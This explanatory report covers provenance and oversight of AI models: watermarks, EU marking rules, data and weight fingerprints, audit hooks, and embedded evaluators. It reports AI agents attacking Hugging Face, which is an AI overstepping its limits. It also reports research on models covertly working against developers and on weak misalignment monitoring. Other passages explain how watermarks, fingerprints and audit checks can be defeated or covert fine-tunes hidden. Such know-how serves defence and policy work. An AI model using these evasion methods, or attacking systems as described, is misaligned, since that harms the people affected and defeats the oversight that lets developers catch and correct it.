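### Claude's watermark

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that new Claude models would watermark their text using a version of SynthID-Text. The watermark covers Anthropic's apps, its API, and Claude sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It applies worldwide because Anthropic had no durable way to limit it by region.

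By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, including several released before August. Text from six of the older models may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changes the settings that control how random the answers are.

By design, the watermark contains nothing about the user, their organisation or the conversation. This protects privacy but limits what an investigator can learn. The newspaper might establish that Claude helped with the council's letters, but it could not find out which officer used it, or whether the account belonged to the council or to a contractor. The test also cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited. A negative result does not rule out AI, since another company's model would have a different key or no watermark.

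Anthropic holds the key, and in August it promised a detection service "soon". A limited service is now in private preview. Regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can apply, as can some companies that have to check marks on their own Claude output. In late November, Stellman (2026) pointed out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people still cannot test for the mark. The newspaper would have a good chance of getting access, but a resident who received one of the letters would probably have none.

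Outsiders also cannot work out how often the service makes mistakes, because Anthropic has not published the watermark's exact settings, as Every notes. The *z* values above show how such a test works, but Claude's detector may need more or less text to reach the same confidence.

### Signed labels on files

When Claude produces an image file, such as a PNG or JPEG, it attaches a Content Credential, a signed note in the file's metadata recording that Claude made or processed the file. The note follows C2PA, an open standard that camera makers and photo-editing software also use.

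The note has an ordinary digital signature, so anyone can check it without a secret key. They can use a C2PA tool or Anthropic's free page, *Check if a file was made with Claude*, which runs in the browser and does not upload the file.

A credential stored in a file's metadata is easy to remove. A screenshot copies the picture without its metadata, and converting or resaving the file can also strip the credential. This often happens by accident, so a missing credential is weak evidence of concealment.

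| | Claude's text watermark | Content Credential on a file |
|---|---|---|
| Where it is | In the choice of words | In metadata attached to the file |
| Who can check it | Anthropic, and organisations it admits to the preview | Anyone |
| Survives copying and pasting | Yes | Not if the copy leaves out the metadata |
| What removes it | Heavy rewriting | A screenshot, conversion or resaving |
| Identifies the user | No | No |

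### The EU's marking rules

Anthropic introduced both marks to comply with Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act. The article requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect that it is artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible.

The duty began on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

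A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it under their own name. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) add that a company becomes a provider if it modifies someone else's system, for example with new training data, and puts the result into service under its own name. If the coding-assistant firm had built its product that way, it would itself be a provider and could not leave compliance to the original developer. The Act exempts systems that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter what the user put in, and some systems that the law authorises for fighting crime.

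A voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, sets out how to comply with Article 50. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted it as adequate. The European Commission (2026) reported that about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Its list of 95 signatories to the providers' section does not include xAI. A provider that does not sign must still comply with Article 50 and must convince the authorities that its own measures are good enough.

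IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, summarises the code's technical measures. Providers should use both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, and should not deliberately remove metadata marks from material that users feed into their systems. They may also keep a log or fingerprints of their systems' outputs. They have to offer a free way to detect their marks and, by 2 February 2027, make their detectors work together so that a fact-checker does not have to try each one separately.

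IPTC understands the code to mean that the public will be able to check content, while Anthropic understands its duty to cover the types of organisation admitted to its preview. The authorities may have to settle this difference, which matters a great deal for outside detection.

Progress also varies between companies. In August, OpenAI's marking work focused mainly on images and audio, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection*. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, notes that no single technique yet meets all four legal requirements and no accepted benchmark exists for measuring them. Providers will at first rely on their own tests.

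A hidden mark is also separate from a visible label. The Act requires visible labels on deepfakes and on some AI-written text about matters of public interest, but publishers can leave the label off an article if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Finding Claude's mark in a newspaper article would therefore not by itself show a breach of the law.

Stan (2026) objects in *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* that Claude's watermark also appears in proofread human text, which the Act exempts. The objection is strong for translations, where Claude chooses every word even though a person supplied the ideas. It is weaker for light proofreading, because the mark would usually be too faint to detect.

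### Rewriting, imitation and secret keys

Paraphrasing weakens a watermark by more than the share of words changed, because each word's score depends on the words before it. Suppose the score depends on the previous four words, and an editor changes one word in five at random. A word keeps its score only if it and the previous four are unchanged, which has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. In the example with 600 matches in 1,000, the expected surplus falls from 100 matches to about 33, and *z* falls from 6.3 to 2.1. Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove Claude's mark completely but that replacing every word will.

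This is a serious weakness when someone knows about the watermark and wants to hide it. It matters less for undeclared office use, where people often paste in the model's answer and make a few changes. The newspaper would have a fair chance of finding the watermark in the council's letters unless the officers were rewriting them thoroughly, in which case the council's claim would be closer to the truth.

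Mixing marked text into a longer document also weakens a simple test. If 9,000 ordinary choices surround the 1,000 marked ones, the whole document has about 5,100 matches in 10,000, and *z* is only 2. Sander and colleagues instead search for the marked passages and score those separately. Their detector still identified the watermark with high confidence when marked text made up a tenth of the document, while tests on the whole document failed. Such a search has to account for the number of passages it tries, since some will score well by chance.

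*DITTO* (An, Park and colleagues, 2025) showed that a different model can also imitate a watermark, so a positive result does not prove where a text came from. An accuser should look for other evidence, such as invoices for the service or drafts saved on the council's computers.

Anyone with a watermark's secret key could edit a text until the mark disappeared, or write text that appeared to carry it, so providers have good reason to guard the key. But outsiders must then rely on the provider to decide who may run the test and to report the result honestly. The provider could partly address this by publishing a cryptographic commitment to its key and giving a copy of the key to an independent auditor, who could repeat disputed tests. The auditor would have to protect the key as carefully as the provider does.

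Watermarking can also change how a model behaves, depending on the method. An older approach secretly divides the vocabulary and makes the model favour one part, which Sander and colleagues say degrades the text. SynthID-Text has one mode that gives up a little quality for a stronger mark and another meant to preserve quality. Google tried the system on about 20 million Gemini answers, and Nature Asia reports that the second mode did not reduce quality. Meta's researchers had people compare unmarked text with text marked by TextSeal 6,000 times in five languages, and found no perceptible difference.

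These results are reassuring for readers, but a statistical test can detect changes that people miss. A watermark may be guaranteed to leave the probabilities unchanged for each word separately but not for a whole answer. If the same few words come up twice, the scores repeat and push the model towards the same choice again, unless the software turns the watermark off for repeats. The MMD test also flags watermarked models, so an operator that starts watermarking its text without announcing it could appear to have changed the model. Adding the watermarked version to the list of permitted configurations that Lu and colleagues propose would avoid this false alarm.

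A watermark is least useful once someone else has a copy of the model. The software that picks words normally adds the watermark, so a thief who has the weights can run them with ordinary random numbers and produce unmarked text. Anyone who downloads an open model can do the same, and an operator can switch off the watermark for its own private use. Some researchers have instead trained open models so that the weights themselves produce the watermark. A model trained on watermarked text can also learn the watermark without anyone intending it.

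## Markers that trace copied models and data

Because a watermark can pass into a model through its training text, a developer may be able to show that a rival copied its model's answers. Related methods trace documents and stolen weights. An owner may want to know any of three things about a suspect model:

- whether someone trained it on the owner's documents
- whether someone trained it on the answers of the owner's model
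- whether someone made it from the weights of the owner's model

Answering each question requires its own marker. For example, a company that copies a model's answers never handles its weights, so a signal hidden in the weights would probably be missing from the copy.

### Documents with a random mark

Suppose a law firm uses a chatbot whose operator promises not to train on customers' files, and the firm wants to check. It could test whether the chatbot can complete sentences from the files, but contracts contain a lot of standard wording, and the chatbot may have been trained on some of it from other sources. The firm has no copy of the chatbot that was definitely never trained on the files, so it can't tell how many sentences such a copy would complete.

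A random mark solves this problem. Before uploading a file, the firm lists 100 possible reference codes, picks one at random and puts it in the file. Later it measures how readily the chatbot produces each of the 100 codes in that context. If the chatbot was not trained on the file, the chosen code is no different from the other 99, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of coming first.

One first place would be weak evidence. If the firm does this separately for 20 files, it should expect 0.2 first places by luck, and the chance of five or more is

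Σ C(20, *j*) × 0.01ʲ × 0.99²⁰⁻ʲ ≈ 0.0000014

where *j* runs from 5 to 20 and C(20, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* files out of 20. A chatbot that had never seen the files would therefore produce such a result about 1.4 times in a million.

*Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (Li, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to mark text with Unicode characters that do not show on the screen. A visible code would spoil a poem, and anyone preparing the training data might notice it. Each mark has eight groups of four characters. The first five groups are the cue and the last three are the reply. The software scatters the groups between the words, mostly putting the cue and the reply in alternate passages.

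To test a model, the auditor gives it passages containing the cue and counts how many continuations include the reply. This count is the mark's score. The auditor then puts each unused mark into the same passages and scores it the same way. Li and colleagues use one mark for a whole collection of documents, and conclude that someone trained the model on the collection only if the collection's mark scores above zero and ranks first. With 100 possible marks, this limits the false positive rate to 1%.

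Researchers fine-tuned two models with 7 billion weights on sets of 1,000 blog posts, poems or news articles, 40 to 60 of which carried a mark. The test detected 29 of the 30 marks. One of the 29 averaged less than one hit per test over three repetitions, so at least one repetition must have missed it. In more than 100,000 attempts, no model produced the reply associated with an unused mark.

The mark's effect depends strongly on how many documents carry it. One of the models produced the reply in 6% of attempts with 30 marked blog posts, 28% with 40, and 43% with 50. Adding unmarked documents did not consistently weaken the effect, even when only 0.25% of the training set carried the mark.

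If the law firm gave each file its own mark, the chatbot would therefore probably not learn any of them. With 800 files, the firm could instead make 20 batches of 40 and give each batch a mark. The same calculation would then apply to batches. Li and colleagues put up to 50 different marks into one training set of 5,000 documents, and the models still produced the replies more than 80% of the time.

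The marks survived six standard procedures for cleaning training data, but an operator who knows about them can delete the invisible characters, so the method works best against careless or unsuspecting operators. Li and colleagues tested it only on fine-tuning that adds a small set of weights, and do not claim it works for the much larger initial training of a model. Even if the law firm's test finds nothing, the operator may still have used the files.

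### Models trained on another model's answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It is a cheap way to copy abilities that were expensive to develop. In January 2025, OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have "inappropriately" used outputs from OpenAI's models, a case cited in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026).

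A student model trained on watermarked answers learns which words tend to follow others, so it picks up some of the watermark's bias towards words that match the secret key. Researchers call this radioactivity. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 2020 paper on images, which showed that a hidden pattern in as little as 1% of the training images left a detectable trace in the model.

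Sander and colleagues measured the effect with their TextSeal watermark. They had a watermarked teacher model with 14 billion weights solve mathematics problems, then trained a student model with 3 billion weights on about 2,350 of the solutions. At each point in those same solutions, they recorded the student's most likely next token, and they scored these predictions with the watermark key. They scored each context only once per solution, because a student can copy a phrase from earlier in the text without having learned the watermark. Over more than a million predictions, the probability of such a high score by chance was below 1 in 10¹⁰⁹.

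The watermark did no visible harm to the student, which answered 79.9% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly, compared with 75.5% for a student of the unmarked teacher. The test is difficult to apply because the tester needs the student's prediction at every point in the texts it was trained on, which in practice usually means having the student's weights. A developer that keeps logs may still have the texts, but it would have to work out which customer's requests were involved.

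### Detecting distillation from the outside

Chang and colleagues designed a test that needs only the student's answers. It relies on gradients. A gradient describes how a model's weights would have to change to make a given text more likely. The tester:

1. asks the suspect model about 1,900 questions on a subject it may have copied, such as mathematics
2. feeds the answers to a small model, briefly trained on unwatermarked answers from the teacher, and computes the average gradient
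3. does the same with answers from the teacher, watermarked first with the real key and then with each of 999 decoy keys
4. removes the parts of the gradients that ordinary models on the same subject have in common
5. ranks the 1,000 keys by how closely their gradients match the suspect's

As with the law firm's codes, the real key has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming first if the suspect never learned from the teacher. Chang and colleagues tested 1,200 students of 24 types. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, their test detected 79% of the students when the watermark scored each token using only the one before it, and 45% when it used the three before it. An earlier test detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively. Most of the students the new test missed had learned little mathematics, so a developer would have less reason to worry about them.

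The tester has to ask about the subject the student model was trained on. When Chang and colleagues tested student models trained on mathematics with questions about programming or general conversation, they detected almost none of them. The test also did no better than chance when a tenth or less of the training examples carried the watermark. Copiers can therefore hide effectively by mixing watermarked examples with enough other data, but a developer whose training data included a few watermarked web pages is also unlikely to be falsely accused.

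Moderate compression of the student hardly affected the results. Stronger compression did affect them, but it also ruined the student's mathematics. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, left at least 93% of students detectable at a 1% false positive rate, but ordinary fine-tuning on unmarked examples cut the detection rate to between 1% and 16%. The earlier test did better in every such case, detecting 3% to 34%. The test that uses the weights and the training texts detected 82% to 100% of the same students, which shows that the watermark was still in the weights.

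Xu and colleagues took a different approach and designed a marker for students to learn. They started from the older kind of watermark that favours a secret part of the vocabulary. It labels half of all tokens green at each step and gives them all the same boost, even those that would be odd choices in the sentence. Xu and colleagues run a small stand-in for the unknown student alongside the teacher, and adjust the teacher's score for each token *t* in proportion to

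*qₜ*(*gₜ* − *L*)

where *qₜ* is the probability that the stand-in gives to the token, *gₜ* is 1 if the token is green and 0 if not, and *L* is the total probability of the green tokens. Suppose the stand-in gives "big" 50%, "large" 40% and "colossal" 10%, and the last two are green. *L* is then 0.5, and the adjustments are −0.25 for "big", +0.20 for "large" and +0.05 for "colossal". The largest boost goes to a word that the student would plausibly use anyway, which is the kind of preference it learns most easily.

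To test a suspect, the developer has it choose the next token in *n* different contexts and calculates the share *s* that are green. A model that never learned from the teacher should score about one half, and the probability of a share as high as *s* is at most

exp(−2*n*(*s* − 0.5)²)

A share of 52% over 10,000 contexts would occur by chance at most about 3 times in 10,000.

In the most realistic version of the experiment, the tester saw only the suspect's answers, and the stand-in was a different model from the student. The test detected 55% of marked students and flagged none of the 100 unmarked ones, whereas the older watermark detected 24%. With only 100 unmarked students, the true false positive rate could still be about 3%.

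A marker of that strength made the teacher's answers much worse. The teacher solved 67% of its mathematics problems, compared with about 80% with a weaker marker. Xu and colleagues suggest marking only the answers to customers suspected of copying, but Chang and colleagues point out that copiers spread their requests over many accounts and resellers. A developer that followed the suggestion would also secretly give worse answers to some innocent customers, much as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5.

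### Habits as markers

A habit in a model's answers can also serve as a marker. Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026), in *Asking Back*, used a system prompt to make a teacher model end its answers with a question about the user's situation. They trained 63 student models from three families of small models, with three variants of the marker and a control. When the teacher asked a question in 91% of its answers, its students did so in 81%, 74% or 41% of theirs, depending on the family. Students of the unmarked teacher did so in less than 2%.

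A teacher model that asked questions in only about 18% of its answers still passed on the habit. Two student model families asked questions slightly less often than the teacher. The third, OLMo, asked them in 32% of its answers, a higher rate that Yang and colleagues could not explain.

Twenty people who talked to marked and unmarked versions rated them within 0.22 points of each other on a five-point scale. The marked versions used the marker in about 20% or 50% of answers, so the study does not show how people would react to a chatbot that almost always asks a question.

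This marker is convenient because the tester only has to read answers, but it is weak evidence on its own. Yang and colleagues deliberately used students with no previous chatbot training, because a trained chatbot might already ask questions, but real suspects usually are trained chatbots. The habit also has no secret key, so the tester cannot calculate the probability that another developer's model acquired it independently. Yang and colleagues also did not test what happens if a copier notices the questions and deletes them before training.

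The four methods compare as follows.

| Marker | What the tester needs | Detection | Cost to quality | After more training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextSeal (Sander and colleagues) | The student's predictions on its own training texts | Chance result below 1 in 10¹⁰⁹ | None found | 82% to 100% detected at 1% false positives |
| Watermark basins (Chang and colleagues) | The student's answers on the copied subject | 45% to 79% at 0.1% false positives | None beyond that of the watermark | At least 93% after reinforcement learning, 1% to 16% after fine-tuning, both at 1% false positives |
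| Antidistillation fingerprinting (Xu and colleagues) | The student's answers | 55%, with no false positives in 100 | About 13 percentage points on mathematics, compared with a weaker marker | Not tested |
| Asking a question (Yang and colleagues) | The student's answers | Habit in 41% to 81% of answers, against under 2% | Not noticeable to 20 people at lower frequencies | Not tested |

A student can inherit a marker even if it never sees the teacher's text. Some developers have a stronger model score the student's own answers and train the student to get higher scores. In *Radioactive Feedback*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) raised or lowered these scores by 5% of the scale for certain harmless habits, such as solving a problem top-down instead of bottom-up. The students gradually adopted the favoured habits. The test detected all eight marked models and flagged none of 40 unmarked ones.

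### Fingerprints in the weights

A copied model may be the developer's own weights with a few changes. In 2024, the makers of Llama3-V withdrew it after outsiders compared it with another team's model, from which it was derived without proper credit. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) mentions this case and that of miqu-1-70b, a company's private model that an anonymous user uploaded to Hugging Face.

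Planted fingerprints are harmless backdoors. Before release, the developer trains the model to give an unusual answer to a secret question, then asks suspect services that question. Natural fingerprints require no change to the model. The developer searches for questions that its model already answers unusually, so this method can also protect models already released.

Neither kind would expose the coding-assistant engineer's fine-tune, because her version comes from the approved model and would normally have the same fingerprint. Fingerprints are more useful when someone steals the weights and runs them elsewhere under another name.

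*Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a natural fingerprint based on multiple-choice questions. Suppose the developer's model answers B to a question and gives D a probability of only 5%. A program searches for text that, when added to the question, makes the same model answer D with a probability of, say, 90%. The added text usually doesn't have this effect on other models, but it often does on fine-tuned or compressed versions of the original. The tester sends many of these questions to the suspect model and counts how often it gives the planned answer.

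To decide which questions to keep, Wu and colleagues calculate a margin:

min{ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)), −ln(*b* / (1 − *b*))}

where *b* is the probability of the planned answer before adding the string and *a* is its probability afterwards. In the example the two values are 2.2 and 2.9, so the margin is 2.2. A larger margin makes derived models more likely to give the planned answer, but if the program pushes too hard the string begins to work on unrelated models as well. Wu and colleagues therefore stop the search once the margin is large enough.

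The average AUC across four model families was 0.986. It was perfect for three of them, which implies about 0.94 for the fourth. TRAP, an earlier natural method, scored 0.79, partly because it was designed to recognise exact copies, so fine-tuning or compression can hide a derived model from it.

Planted fingerprints vary more in durability. Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *iSeal* that fine-tuning easily removes one early type, while later designers trained theirs to be more durable. Nasery and colleagues note that designers now commonly test planted fingerprints against unrelated fine-tuning, compression and merging (blending the weights of several models). Many report good results, and MergePrint's designers built it specifically to survive merging.

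A tester who has the suspect model's weights can also compare them, or the model's internal activity, directly with the original's. Wu and colleagues say these internal features remain stable in derived models. Xiong and colleagues object that a false claimant could demand a company's weights for comparison and then steal them, so they consider tests that only query the suspect model more practical in a lawsuit.

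### When the host tries to hide the copy

Fine-tuning and compression may weaken a fingerprint by accident, and a thief has a reason to remove it. Nasery and colleagues showed that a dishonest host could defeat ten published fingerprinting schemes, eight of them completely, while keeping the model useful to customers.

One response is to accept any answer containing the key phrase, rather than require an exact answer that the host can spoil by changing a word. The host must then interfere more to avoid detection, which damages its own service. But an unrelated model is also more likely to pass this looser test by accident. Changes of wording matter less in the multiple-choice method, because the tester reads only the chosen letter. However, Wu and colleagues assume that the host answers the tester's questions like anyone else's. A host that rejected strange-looking text could block many of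 the tester's questions.

Xiong and colleagues designed iSeal for cases where a thief controls the model and the servers. It keeps part of the fingerprint outside the model. A registration authority creates a random key of 32 hexadecimal digits (about 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities) and uses it to build an encoder that scrambles text. The authority also chooses some secret texts, and the developer trains the model to recover them from their scrambled versions.

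In a dispute, a judge scrambles one of the texts, sends it to the suspect service and measures how closely the answer resembles the original. An error-correcting code adds redundant information to the expected answer so that the judge can recover the text if the host has altered parts of it. The judge uses a different text in each dispute, so a thief who sees one test cannot simply train the model to fail the next.

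iSeal identified all 12 models in Xiong and colleagues' experiments despite more than ten kinds of attack, while the success rate of earlier methods fell to zero under some of them. It was not among the ten schemes that Nasery and colleagues defeated, so independent evidence would be valuable. A host might also refuse scrambled requests because they look nothing like normal questions. The judge could then draw attention to the refusal, but would have no match to show a court.

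### False accusations

An accuser who chooses a marker after examining the suspect model can always find one that fits. In the law firm's test, one of the 100 codes must rank first for each batch of files, whether or not the operator used the files. If the firm could wait for the results before choosing which code to say it had planted, it could appear to prove that any chatbot had trained on its files.

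Natural fingerprints have a similar problem. Xiong and colleagues point out that anyone who can query a model can look for its unusual answers and present them as evidence of ownership. A thief could do this with a stolen model and accuse the real developer of copying it. The test would correctly show that the two models are related, but not which came first.

For these reasons a trusted third party should hold the marker before any dispute begins. The third party could draw the marks at random, give one to the owner and publish a dated commitment to it. The suspect could not then reasonably claim that someone designed the test around its model. If the third party also runs the test, neither side needs to see the full set of secret questions, which a thief could use to help remove the fingerprint.

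The invisible marks also need such a body, to keep a register so that no two owners receive the same mark. Li and colleagues, who propose this register, suggest that append-only public logs could reduce how much everyone has to trust that body. A dated commitment to a text watermark's key would similarly help, because the test with 999 decoys is convincing only if the developer chose the real key before looking at the suspect.

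Registration does not prevent errors that come from testing many models. A publisher that tests 500 models at a false positive rate of 1% should expect about five false alarms even if no one used its work. It could reduce this number by using a larger set of possible marks, or by requiring several batches of documents to give the same result. It should also set the threshold in advance and report how many models it tested.

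A correct match can still mislead people about who is to blame. Li and colleagues acknowledge that someone could copy a known mark into unrelated documents, which an innocent developer might then use. A developer might also buy a collection of texts without knowing that it contains a rival's answers, or have a licence to use those answers. The marker would be equally strong in all these cases, so an investigator would need the developer's records of where its training data came from.

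## Audit hooks and inspectors with inside access

Outsiders cannot see a company's records of its training data, its list of training jobs or the hashes of the weights on its servers unless the company gives them access. It can do this through an audit hook, a point built into a system where a third party can read, query or record what the system does. It can also let inspectors work inside the company. Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to admit inspectors in 2026. Hooks for detecting covert changes mostly remain proposals, apart from services such as Apple's that let customers' devices request an attestation.

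### Five kinds of hook

The table describes five hooks that would help in a case like the coding assistant's. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, usually made during training.

| Hook | Who triggers it | What it returns | What could expose a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unannounced hash request | An auditor, at random times | The hash of the weights that a server has loaded | An attestation from the chip, or a rerun of that server's answers |
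| Read access to logs | An auditor, or a customer asking about their own requests | Log entries, with proof that they are in the log | A customer's receipt with no matching entry, or a tree head that a witness saved |
| Replay service | A customer or auditor who doubts an answer | Whether the declared weights give the same answer again | Answers from another model, planted by the auditor, that the service fails to reject |
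| Checkpoint comparison | An auditor, after an update or a complaint | How two versions of the weights differ | Hashes published when the operator saved each version |
| Register of training jobs | The operator, which files each job before it starts | The starting weights, data, code and result of every job | Chip use, or weights on a server, that match no job |

Requesting a hash takes the least effort, but it is also the easiest hook to cheat. The operator already knows the approved hash, so it could send that value every time without examining the weights. An auditor who has a copy of the approved weights can prevent this by sending a new nonce with each request and asking for

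H(*nonce* ‖ *weights*)

The operator then needs the whole approved file to compute the reply. But it could keep that file on a spare disk while serving the engineer's version, so the auditor still needs an attestation or a rerun to check that the hashed weights are the ones in use. An ordinary hash may be enough if the engineer is acting alone and does not control the program that computes it.

The requests should come at random times, because she could load the approved model just before a scheduled one. If the auditor sends *r* requests an hour on average and her model is loaded for *t* hours, the chance that at least one request arrives in that time is

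1 − e^(−*rt*)

If the auditor sends a request every two hours on average, there is a 95% chance that at least one will arrive while a model is loaded for six hours. With one request a day on average, the chance is 22%. The auditor should also set a short deadline, or the operator could reload the approved weights before replying. A server that hashes its weights as it loads them can meet the deadline even with a very large model.

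Someone reading a log can check the records in it more easily than they can detect missing ones. In Beshane's system, every record has a number, so deleting one leaves a gap. But the system does not prevent an operator from restoring an older copy of the whole log, which has no gaps. A customer with a receipt for a request made after that copy could expose the change. The system also accepts whatever model name the caller supplies, so an auditor should compare the log with hashes from the servers.

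If the register lists no training between two checkpoints, comparing them is simple because any difference is evidence of an undeclared change. After a declared update, the weights will differ anyway, so the auditor has to work out whether the update did something it should not have. The comparison can run on the operator's premises and return only which parts changed and by how much, so the weights never leave the site.

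The register connects the other hooks. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep auditable records of the training data they used and its sources, and the register could include these records. Every hash a server reports should then trace back, through registered jobs, to an approved starting model. The hash of the engineer's version would fail this check unless she had registered her job and left auditors a description of it.

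There seem to be no published detection rates for such hooks. Banerjee and Aarne recommend US government exercises in which intelligence agencies test AI companies' security and private firms try to poison the companies' models. An exercise could also include a few unregistered fine-tunes to measure how many the hooks detect.

### Comparing declared jobs with chip use

An auditor can check for undeclared training by comparing the time the chips were busy with the computing time the registered jobs should have needed. This works well for finding a large training run but poorly for finding a covert fine-tune.

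Training a model with *N* weights on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* operations. Suppose the engineer fine-tunes a model with 70 billion weights on 5,000 examples of 2,000 tokens each, or 10 million tokens in total. She needs at most

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁷ = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations

The figure is an upper limit because training a small set of added weights takes fewer operations. A modern chip has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might reach 40% of that in practice, so one chip would need about 10,500 seconds, or roughly three hours. The weights alone fill 140 gigabytes, more than many chips can hold, so she would probably use several. On 16 chips the job would take about 11 minutes.

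A company with 100,000 chips has 2.4 million chip-hours available each day. Her job uses about three of them, or one in 800,000. If the company can account for its chip use to within 0.1%, up to 2,400 chip-hours a day remain unexplained, enough for about 800 jobs like hers. By contrast, training a model of the same size from scratch on 15 trillion tokens would occupy all 100,000 chips for nearly two days, which even rough accounts would show.

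The comparison works better for a small company. If the coding-assistant firm rents 64 chips, her job accounts for about 1/500 of a day's use, and an itemised bill might reveal it.

Large companies can also keep more detailed records of chip use. The software that assigns jobs to chips normally records which job ran on which chip and when. An auditor with those records could look for 16 chips that were busy for 11 minutes with no registered job, no matter how many other chips the company has. The records are useful only if the engineer cannot edit them.

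She could still hide her training inside a registered job. Suppose she declares a fine-tune on 100 million tokens but uses 110 million. If the chips achieve between 35% and 45% of their maximum speed, the declared job should take between 26 and 33 chip-hours, so three extra hours would probably look normal. To catch her, the auditor would have to check the data or repeat randomly chosen parts of the training.

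The employee could also train on chips rented elsewhere, for perhaps $10, and her employer's chips would show no extra use. She would have to copy the weights out of the company, which good security might prevent, and then load the modified weights onto its servers, where an unannounced hash request could detect them. Accounting for chip use therefore can't replace checking the weights on the servers.

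### Inspectors at Anthropic and OpenAI

An inspector can ask questions that nobody thought of when designing the hooks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late for some of the most serious risks. Its main example is a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face. The problem arose in development, long before the final version that outsiders usually test. Apollo Research also points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model.

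In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the first team came from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

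Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), quotes the terms of publication. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

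In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised access like that of employees. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations as its first assessors, whose tasks are narrower. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the evaluators' tasks at OpenAI. Apollo Research will study whether models covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and plans to test OpenAI's monitoring separately. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will analyse training runs, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's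 task looks a lot like contract work.

The published terms are clearest for three of these arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Continuing | Four months, with six people | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Internal tools and staff | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records; approved staff | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
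| Redactions | Preset categories only | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | No veto | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent evidence, to publish what staff say | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access and will report what OpenAI granted or refused. It will also give its full findings, including the parts the public cannot see, to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly what limited its work.

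Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

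The restriction on conversations could make covert changes harder to detect. If a colleague of the engineer noticed an unexplained training job, a private conversation with an inspector might be the easiest way to report it. At OpenAI, when an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantial discussion. This requirement would discourage many people from mentioning a suspicion about a manager.

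### What METR learned from the inside

METR's review of 20 October shows how private evidence can change an outsider's view. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers the part of Anthropic's August risk report about misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developers did not intend. The review relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic engaged the reviewers before announcing the new access and had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions.

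Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to the safeguards and training. Based on examples left out of the public report, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Someone who read only the public version could have reached the same overall conclusion but trusted the monitoring too much.

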